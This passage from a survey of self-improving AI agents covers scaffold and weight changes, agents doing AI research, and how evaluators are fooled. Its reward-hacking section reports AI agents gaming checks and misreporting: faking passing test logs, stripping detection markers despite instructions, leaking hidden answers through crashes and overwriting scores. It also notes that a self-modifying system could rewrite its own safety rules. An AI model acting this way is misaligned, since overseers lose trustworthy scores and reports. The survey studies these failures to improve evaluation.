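This comes close to the fair comparison of old and new improvers needed to support a claim of recursion. The experienced improver started from the same simple agent as the inexperienced one, had the same number of attempts and did far better in a field it had never seen. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no gain in the equivalent test.

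The reason, judging by the improver's notes and code, seems to be that it had developed methods useful for improving almost anything. It had built a log of scores across versions, a memory for conclusions, and a check that raises an alarm when nearly all answers are the same. In one entry, it noted that version 66 had begun to accept 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%, which it attributed to an overcorrection in the version before. In the next entry, it set out stricter criteria for rejection.

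Two caveats apply to this result. The starting grader again scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The advantage of experience also shrank with time. When both kinds of hyperagent could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations, the experienced ones reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Experience gave the improver a head start, but the experiment does not show that it helped the improver reach a higher score in the end. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and the paper states that it has not established self-accelerating improvement.

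#### What people still fixed

The hyperagents could not change the underlying model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers kept these fixed partly for safety and to stop the agents from gaming the evaluation.

In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from one that chose at random. In every run they soon reinvented a standard method that gives little-tried options a bonus. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. These differences could be due to chance, and they give no sign that the agents were better than people at designing the search.

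### Changing the weights as well

Both systems leave the model unchanged, and a scaffold cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. SIA, a system from the company Hexo Labs, can change both the scaffold and the model. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model whose weights anyone can train.

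After each round, the improver reads the full record of what the agent did, then either rewrites the scaffold or picks a method to train the model. The training leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones, a common way to save computing power. In the experiments, the improver began by rewriting the scaffold and switched to training when progress stalled.

One task was to read a description of a Chinese criminal case and name the right charge out of 191. The first agent got 13.5% right. Changes to the scaffold raised this to 50.0%, mostly by having the agent build a conventional text classifier based on short character sequences. Weight training then raised it to 70.1%, against a previous best of 45.0%. On the two other tasks, the combination also beat scaffold changes alone:

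| Task | Previous best | SIA with both kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the criminal charge | 45.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of processor code used in protein prediction | 1,161 microseconds | 1,017 microseconds |
| Removing noise from single-cell gene data (0 to 1, higher is better) | 0.240 | 0.289 |

The legal score of 70.1% may overstate how well the agent would handle new cases. During weight training, the model wrote classification programs, and the system rewarded them according to how they did on the same test cases that produced the final score. Hebbar and colleagues interpret the gain from training as "domain intuition" that no scaffold could provide. Their own account of the legal task fits a narrower explanation, that the model learned to write better classifiers for this data set.

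SIA is also not recursive in the surveys' sense, because one agent improves another, as in Weco AI's AIDE², and the improver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed the same throughout. SIA does show that a single loop can choose between editing code and training weights, which the kind of self-improving researcher Recursive wants would have to do.

### Choosing changes without running the tasks

In most of these designs, testing uses more compute than any other step. A search that produces 100 agents and tries each on 60 tasks has to run 6,000 attempts, many of them by agents that lead to no improvement. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, November 2026) presents ELITE, a method that decides which changes to pass on without running any new agent on a task.

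Each generation starts from one parent. A model reads the parent's code, lists several specific weaknesses and proposes a remedy for each. The system then implements each remedy in a separate copy of the parent, so that the results are easy to compare. Automatic checks discard versions that do not compile, lack a required part or change files they shouldn't.

A model then compares the surviving versions, looking for mechanisms that work well together, duplicate each other, conflict, are only half finished or add needless complexity. Suppose two versions have gained similar tools for searching code, and a third has gained a memory of failed attempts. The model might keep the better search tool and the memory, and rewrite both to work together in the parent. The combined version replaces the parent only if it passes a stricter set of checks, including a trial of its main functions.

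On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. From the same start, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by its descendants' performance, reached 88.3%. The three final scores differ by fewer than two tasks. ELITE needed about a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time and a third of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. Without further changes, ELITE's final agent scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of SWE-bench, and 69.3% on Polyglot.

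ELITE resembles the original Gödel machine in accepting rewrites based on reasoning about the code, but it relies on a model's judgment instead of the proof Schmidhuber required. That judgment seems to be good enough for coding agents, perhaps because models have been trained on a lot of text about what makes such agents work. It would be less reliable for a kind of change that nobody has tried before. ELITE also cannot detect when a plausible change has made the agent worse, as long as the program still runs. The automatic checks were essential, since performance collapsed when Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the filter for broken versions.

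### Does a system need a complete description of itself?

Every system so far received its own code from the people who set it up. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang ask what a system would need if nobody gave it that code. They base their approach on John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build copies of themselves. Von Neumann gave the machine a blueprint of itself, which it both follows to build its offspring and copies into the offspring.

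The argument concerns complete directed self-modification. A system has this ability if it can write any content it chooses into any part of its own source while leaving the rest unchanged, and can still do so afterwards. The argument rests on two hypotheses:

- **Self-containment:** nobody outside supplies the system with any part of its own source code.
- **Directedness:** the system itself works out each modification from its current source and whatever inputs it receives. Rewards from outside are allowed, but random damage and edits by somebody else are not.

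If the system makes an empty edit, one that changes nothing, it must reproduce its entire source code exactly. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must store a more compact description and the code to expand it. Programmers have long done this in quines, short programs that print their own source code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can in general obtain and use its own code.

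One step of the argument assumes that the system writes out its whole successor each time. This is open to objection because a program can edit a file in place, changing line 40 without reproducing the other lines.

Real systems avoid the problem more simply, because they do not satisfy the first hypothesis. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code sits in a folder that the agent can open, so the agent does not need to reconstruct anything. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this exception, but say that such a system still depends on outside support and is not truly autonomous. That is a high standard, because every working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, as *Hyperagents* points out. An agent that depends on a disk to store its code can still improve that code.

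The second hypothesis fits these systems better, though not perfectly. A hyperagent works out its own edits, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine a separate model identifies what needs changing and the agent only works out how to change it.

None of these systems has the ability the theorem is about, either. The folder contains the scaffold, while the model runs on a company's servers, and the agent cannot choose a weight and set it to a new value. SIA does change weights, but it does so by training, which shifts many weights at once in whatever direction raises the reward. Neither the improver nor anyone else needs to know what each weight does. Lasting improvements to both scaffold and weights are therefore possible without a complete self-description.

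The theorem matters more for ambitions like Richard Socher's, in which an AI has access to everything that produced it. A company could satisfy the formal requirement by giving the system its code, training data and weights as files. The system might not be able to use them well, because a model's weights are far too large for it to read at once, and a copy of them does not show what a given change would do. Even with a complete self-description, the system would still need to test its changes, because Rice's theorem still applies.

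A system that can rewrite all of its source code can also rewrite any safety rule stored there, along with the check that enforces the rule. A firm limit therefore has to be stored somewhere the system cannot modify, which is where *Hyperagents* keeps its evaluator.

### One change, from failure log to stored child

The Darwin Gödel Machine did improve its edit tool, but the details of the following example are invented to show how such a change passes through the loop.

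The first agent, which solves 12 of 60 tasks, receives a report that a program prints some dates in the wrong order. It finds the faulty line in a 900-line file. Its edit tool can only overwrite whole files, so the model has to rewrite all 900 lines. It fixes the faulty line but leaves out a small function near the end, and the project's tests fail.

The diagnosing model receives the log, the attempted fix, the test results and the agent's code. It identifies that the fix deleted a function unrelated to the bug. The editing tool will cause the same accident in any large file, and a warning to be more careful might help only a little. The model therefore produces a report proposing two new commands, one that shows a range of lines and one that replaces a given passage. The second should make no change if the passage occurs more than once, because it could otherwise edit the wrong occurrence.

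The agent gets this report as its next task. It opens the file that defines its edit tool and adds the two commands. It still has to use the old tool to do this, so it must rewrite the whole file without losing anything.

The changed copy, called the child, starts up, shows on the first ten tasks that it can still edit code, and goes on to the other fifty. It solves 16 of the 60, four more than its parent. The difference could be luck, but the program does not require proof that the child is better. It stores the child in the archive, with its score and a record of its parent, because the child runs and can edit code.

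The formula for choosing parents gives the child a weight of about 0.09. The parent's weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02 because it now has a working child. The child is therefore nearly four times as likely as its parent to be chosen next to modify itself, and when it is chosen, it can edit its code by replacing a few lines.

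## How much AI research can agents do without people?

Agents now outperform skilled people on many research tasks in which a program can score every attempt, but they have done much worse when they had to decide what counts as a good answer. The tasks studied range from speeding up a given program to answering questions that academics had spent months on.

### Improving a given program

In the most tightly specified studies, people choose the program and the measure of success, and the agent looks for changes that raise the score. Anthropic runs a test of this kind on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person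 needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

This does not mean that Claude could make the training of a real model 52 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and considers comparisons informative only when they use the same code. The test is also small. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Anthropic's internal evaluation of automated research uses a machine with ordinary processors, whereas companies train large models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs).

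In June 2026 Socher's company, Recursive, published results on three benchmarks where other people and their agents had already found most of the easy gains:

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
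| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 kernels, small programs that do a model's calculations on a GPU | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measure how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On SOL-ExecBench, a score of 1.0 is the hardware's estimated limit. The first two results are improvements of just under 3%, and the third closes 18% of the remaining gap to that limit.

These gains are small, but the competition was strong. The previous NanoChat record came from a public collaboration between several dozen people and hundreds of their agents, and the NanoGPT record had been improved over two years. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, the small NanoGPT speedrun matters because one contribution to it, the Muon optimiser, is now used in much larger models such as Kimi K2. METR also counts four recent contributions to the speedrun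 by AI agents as of April 2026, so Recursive's system was not the first to compete in it.

On NanoChat, the system combined many changes, including a better short-term memory for the model and different compiler settings. It also improved a deliberately basic starting program from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive does not claim that the system rediscovered the project's techniques independently, because the language models inside it may have learned them from their training data. The company chose all three benchmarks because they give fast, clear feedback with little noise, which much of AI research lacks.

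### Improving the agent that does the research

Weco AI's AIDE² applies the same kind of search to a research agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop tests how good a research agent is:

1. The inner agent receives a working program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of an image classifier.
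2. It edits the program, runs it, looks at the score and edits again, until it has spent a fixed sum of money.
3. It hands in one version, which the system scores on data the agent has never seen.
4. Once the agent has done this for every task, the average of the hidden scores becomes its grade.

The outer loop uses these grades to improve the agent:

5. An outer agent reads the earlier inner agents and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one so far.
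6. The rewritten agent goes through steps 1 to 4 with the same budget.
7. If it gets a higher grade, it replaces the old agent, and the next rewrite starts from it.

Because the budget is fixed, a version can't get a better grade simply by spending more. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which the company's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

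Because the loop had selected agents by these grades, Srikanth and colleagues also compared the agents on four benchmarks not used for selection. The final agent matched or exceeded the production agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any of the selection tasks. An earlier version outperformed the final agent on two of the four, so later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark.

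The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring program, and its prompts contained the full history of its attempts. The final agent switched between five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on its best program. It also read a short summary instead of the full history. On two of the benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

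Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the outer agent, which does the rewriting, stayed the same for all eight days, so the main run is ordinary self-improvement by the surveys' test. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, the product of two years of human work, and it ran on a stronger model than the inner agents. Since this agent wrote every change, the loop relied on those two years of work and did not replace them in eight days.

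A separate experiment, the "ignition test", did make the process recursive. Srikanth and colleagues promoted the version from step 47 to the outer role and compared it with the production agent. Each improved the same inner agent in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the promoted agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the promoted agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but with three runs each this could be chance. So an improved agent can take over as the improver without obvious harm, but it is still unclear whether it does the job better. Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive test would cost too much.

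### Changing how a model learns

Much of the work in these studies is tuning. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can also design better training algorithms, which every later model could use. Agents worked on ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to rewrite the training code, and could check its ideas only against a substitute for the final measure that took less compute. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model.

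On the scoring scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the result of the original algorithm and 1.0 is a perfect result. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six systems, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model.

Chi and colleagues could classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 altered only things like the length of training or its hyperparameters, the numerical settings that people normally choose in advance. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by giving it a different error to minimise. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems changed how the model learns more often, so those changes may not explain the whole difference. The share of agents that attempted them rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at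 the highest.

One codebase trained a model on board puzzles by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards for success. The agents that achieved a perfect score there instead generated many boards, worked out the best move at every step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. They had recognized that a different known method suited the problem better, a research skill that few submissions showed.

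Chi and colleagues did not test any people, so the low scores don't show that agents are worse than people. A score of 1.0 is also unattainable on some tasks. On one, a model would have to predict every word of a text with certainty.

### An open problem with a fixed score

Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision gave agents much more freedom. The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, and it stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

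share recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model judges 60% of cases correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model trains on the weak model's answers instead and reaches 70%, it has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They proposed ideas, trained models, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that scored them. In five days they recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%.

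The people in this comparison adjusted known methods, whereas the agents could invent their own. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 for the two researchers if they worked eight-hour days. The agents could also check their score an unlimited number of times, so some of the 97% may come from fitting their methods to the test set.

People had also given each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few popular approaches and progressed more slowly. But more detailed guidance did not help. In earlier trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to experiment, because they could not start with a quick, small test of a doubtful assumption.

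The agents' discoveries transferred unevenly. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while a second one worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since the method depends on the model's own judgements and they tried only one simple way of getting them. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

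### Open research questions

In most research, nobody can compute a score for the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

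One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional GPU credit. The researchers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

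The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would hit errors they could not resolve.

Both authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when those ideas failed. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests. With more than a hundred hours left, it began to argue that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method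 after five.

The agents' own AI review tool never recommended acceptance, and its reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To check that the scaffold was not the cause of the results, they repeated the task about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. That agent found more realistic data but again made no new contribution, and it used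 up its $3,000 in just over two days.

In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist, a system that comes up with its own research directions, to a peer-reviewed conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of research ability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

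In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people gave a coding agent a research area in one or two sentences, and the agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low in novelty. Nobody had checked these reviewers' verdicts against human decisions, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge the papers.

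### Measuring research judgement

Research judgement, which many researchers call taste, is skill in choosing problems, picking informative experiments and knowing when to abandon an approach. It is hard to measure because bad code can make a good idea fail. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore divides the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments and reports back.

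The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budget, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. The benchmark measures how much GPU time a model needs to match that standard. If the best human attempt took 40 hours and the model equalled it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

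Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models have become much faster at reaching an expert's result, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025. Their ability to surpass that result has grown more slowly, as the quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only about every fifteen months.

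Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions for original ideas. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, and the same was true of the human experts' submissions. Most of the better attempts, by models and people alike, combined published methods, so this benchmark can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

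Anthropic tested a different part of judgement, the choice of what to do next. It found 129 moments in real sessions between its researchers and Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

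The sample consists of moments when researchers made mistakes, so a model could win many comparisons by suggesting something sensible. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won 20% of those comparisons, it would win more than half overall only if researchers had made mistakes at two-thirds or more of all the moments compared. Anthropic does not report how often its researchers make mistakes, but the rate is unlikely to be that high.

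### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in who chose the question, what feedback the agent received and which model it used:

| Study | Who set the question | Feedback during the work | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-code test | Anthropic | The final measure itself | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times faster; a person reaches 4 times |
| AI4AI-Bench | The researchers | A cheap substitute for the final measure | Claude Opus 5, the best of six | 0.250; the original algorithm scores 0.1 |
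| Weak-to-strong researcher | Anthropic, which also suggested directions | The final measure itself | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% of the gap; people recovered 23% |
| TasteVal | The researchers | A score on similar data | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| NeurIPS questions | The papers' authors | Written reviews by AI | Claude Opus 4.8 | Two rejections |

The choice of model does not fully explain these results. Opus 4.6 succeeded at weak-to-strong supervision, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed on the NeurIPS questions. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, which is not clearly different from the best experts. The same model can therefore come close to experts when it has a defined problem and a score, yet still write a paper that experts reject. Stronger models may also do better on open questions, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of these models.

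Feedback seems to matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn reran four of their tasks without telling the model how they would score its work. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it fits the other results. An agent that can see a reliable score soon learns that an idea is bad and moves on. Without one, it has to decide how large a test to run and whether a failure counts against the idea or only against the test. The agents working on the NeurIPS questions got both decisions wrong. The AI reviews didn't make up for this, because they mixed decisive objections with many minor ones and the agents gave both similar weight.

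The person who sets the question has already done some of the research. Wen and colleagues had to find a problem on which progress was possible, define a numerical score for it and remove shortcuts from the data before their agents could begin. They conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

The results suggest that agents have some parts of research judgement and lack others. They can choose useful experiments for a defined problem about as well as experts, and the newest models may do it better. They are worse at telling a real effect from noise. There is strong evidence that they gave up on promising ideas too early and then stuck to a poor plan in the runs on the two NeurIPS questions, but these are very few cases. TasteVal does not test whether agents can choose problems worth solving. Two other systems chose their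 own problems, but there is little evidence that they chose well. Human reviewers rated one of the AI Scientist's three papers above a workshop's threshold, and only AI reviewers judged the other system's five papers.

How much this matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents can already do much of that. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Even incremental research requires somebody to notice when weeks of small gains on a benchmark no longer help the model the company wants to build. Anthropic's staff discovered that the weak-to-strong method had this problem when they tried it on a production model. The agents could not have discovered it, because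 they worked only with small models and the score that people had given them.

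## How can a system tell whether a change to itself is an improvement?

A self-improving system can judge a change only indirectly, by the evaluator's score, and it keeps whatever scores well. Suppose the tests for a bug-fixing agent try each repair on three inputs, and one version starts writing code that handles only those three. It outscores a version that attempts general repairs but sometimes fails, so the system keeps it. Later versions inherit the habit, and their records lead the component that proposes changes to reinforce it. A bad test in ordinary software lets through one bad change, but in a self-improving system it also affects whatever writes the next change.

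A version can score higher without being better if it gets lucky, exploits a flaw in the test, or fits itself to a test that no longer measures anything new.

### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose an improver writes 100 variants of an agent, and none is better than the original. In the long run each fixes half of all bugs. The system tests each variant on its own random sample of 200 bugs. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

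√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variants will score between 46.5% and 53.5%. The best of 100 such scores lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the winner scores about 59%. A loop that keeps the top scorer records a gain of nine points when nothing has improved.

The illusion grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of tasks. This is the average gain that the best variant appears to make when all are equally good:

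| Variants | 60 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 2,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 21 points | 11 points | 4 points |

A fresh test set removes this inflation. If the winner tries 200 new bugs, its earlier luck doesn't affect the result, and it will score about 50%, give or take 3.5 points. But the fresh set works only as a check on a version already chosen. If all 100 variants take the new test and the system keeps the best, the winning score will again be about nine points too high.

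A lucky score can also block later progress by becoming the score to beat. A variant that really fixes 53% of bugs would beat the false 59% only about one time in twenty. The research agent AIDE² runs this risk because each new version is compared with the best score so far. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search.

More testing helps, but the number of tests needed rises steeply as the gain gets smaller. To separate a true two-point gain from no gain by two standard errors, each version would have to try about 5,000 bugs. Giving both versions the same bugs reduces that number, because some of the noise cancels out. Many systems test far less. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent may add a lasting rule to its own instructions only if the rule fixes a problem without breaking something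 that worked before. The check replays at most five past sessions, so a small gain may be due to chance.

Prime Intellect was stricter in its 153 runs of AI agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The average error had to be 3.27859 or lower, slightly below the nominal target of 3.28. That margin reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. But an agent that submitted 100 recipes no better than the nominal target would still have nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted.

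Some agents fail to recognise when a score is only noise. In one experiment in *research loops and self-improvement* (2026), a solo research project, the evaluator returned a random number close to a fixed value, whatever the agent did. None of the three OpenAI models tested realised that the score was meaningless. GPT-5.5 noticed that results varied with the seed, so it tried more seeds, which only gave it more chances of a lucky score. Prime Intellect's agents did better in 62 of about 100 runs, where they measured the noise instead of trusting the figure in their instructions, which was slightly too large. Most of these runs were near the top of the results.

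### Reward hacking

Testing a changed version again on new tasks can show whether its first score was due to luck. If the version scored well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, though, it may do equally well on the new tasks, because the same flaw is still there.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how an agent wrote a fake log of passing tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the model was working from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

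The researchers then asked the system to stop fabricating tool output. They added markers to the output of real tools. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool, and the score went down. Some versions reduced the fabrication honestly. Another removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, and got a perfect score because the evaluator had nothing to detect. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that such cheating was more frequent when the agent could see the scoring functions. The researchers caught the cheating because the archive records every change.

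Programs that write GPU kernels have supplied many more examples, because speed is easy to score but correctness is hard to check fully. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating. In one, the generated kernel calls the standard routine it was supposed to replace. In another, the kernel contains new code in a branch that never runs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a less obvious trick. The evaluator computes the correct answer first and may leave it in the GPU's memory. A kernel that requests memory without clearing it can receive the memory holding that answer and return it without doing the calculation.

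The company Recursive encountered reward hacking on all three benchmarks in its first results, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. On the kernel benchmark, some submissions stored earlier outputs, carried data over between runs or manipulated the timing. Recursive made its automatic checks stricter as the search got better at finding loopholes.

Agents have found ways around other kinds of tests too. The essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case from the Meta-Agent Challenge, in which AI systems build agents. One system built a solver that crashed on purpose so that its error messages would contain the hidden answers. The system then read those answers and submitted them.

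#### How common is it?

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, covers thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly tried to improve a piece of code. The agents saw one set of evaluations, and the researchers scored the results on another. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm contests, the score visible to the agents rose but the researchers' score did not. The share of such cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

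These figures include both outright cheating and code that accidentally fits the visible tests too closely. An improvement loop would keep the code in either case. The increase over time matters more than this distinction because self-improvement depends on long searches.

AIDE² is an encouraging exception. Srikanth and colleagues had several versions of its agent write kernels that ran fast in isolation, then tested whether the kernels also sped up programs that train real models. The first agent's kernels failed in 55% of cases and the final agent's in 32%, compared with 39% for the agent that Weco's staff had built. The loop had never selected agents for passing this test. But there were only 38 cases, so the fall from 21 failures to 12 is only just larger than chance would plausibly produce, and the final agent had just three fewer failures than the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues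 also cannot tell which rewrites caused the fall.

The problem grows with the size of the job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might also group the rows and filter the groups.

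Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups it made the worst cases worse.

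Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is debatable because an agent may try to make the features work together and fail. Either way, the visible score overstates the result.

#### Do better models cheat less?

In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches the opposite conclusion based on other benchmarks, in which models cheated more often and more subtly as they improved.

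A second experiment in *research loops and self-improvement* suggests how both can be true. This time the evaluator always returned the same number. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, the weakest of the three models in this respect, never noticed and therefore never cheated. GPT-5.5 noticed, in some runs after only five experiments, and first tried to repair the evaluator. Lower scores were better, so it then overwrote the score with zero, then negative numbers, and finally minus infinity. After that no experiment could improve the score, so it went back to ordinary research.

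A better model completes more of the work properly, which reduces the kind of gap that SpecBench measures. It is also better at finding flaws in an evaluator, though it may not exploit them. Prime Intellect had another model check its runs every hour. That model reported no cheating in hundreds of reports, but Prime Intellect's rules already prohibited tricks that earlier models had used.

### When a fixed test runs out

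Even an honest agent with a flawless evaluator will eventually stop learning from the same test, because a score out of 100 cannot rise for ever. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, turn this into a criterion for self-improving agents. Let V<sub>0</sub> be the starting quality of an agent's work, B the highest quality it can reach, and η<sub>t</sub> the gain in round t. Then

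η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + η<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ B − V<sub>0</sub>

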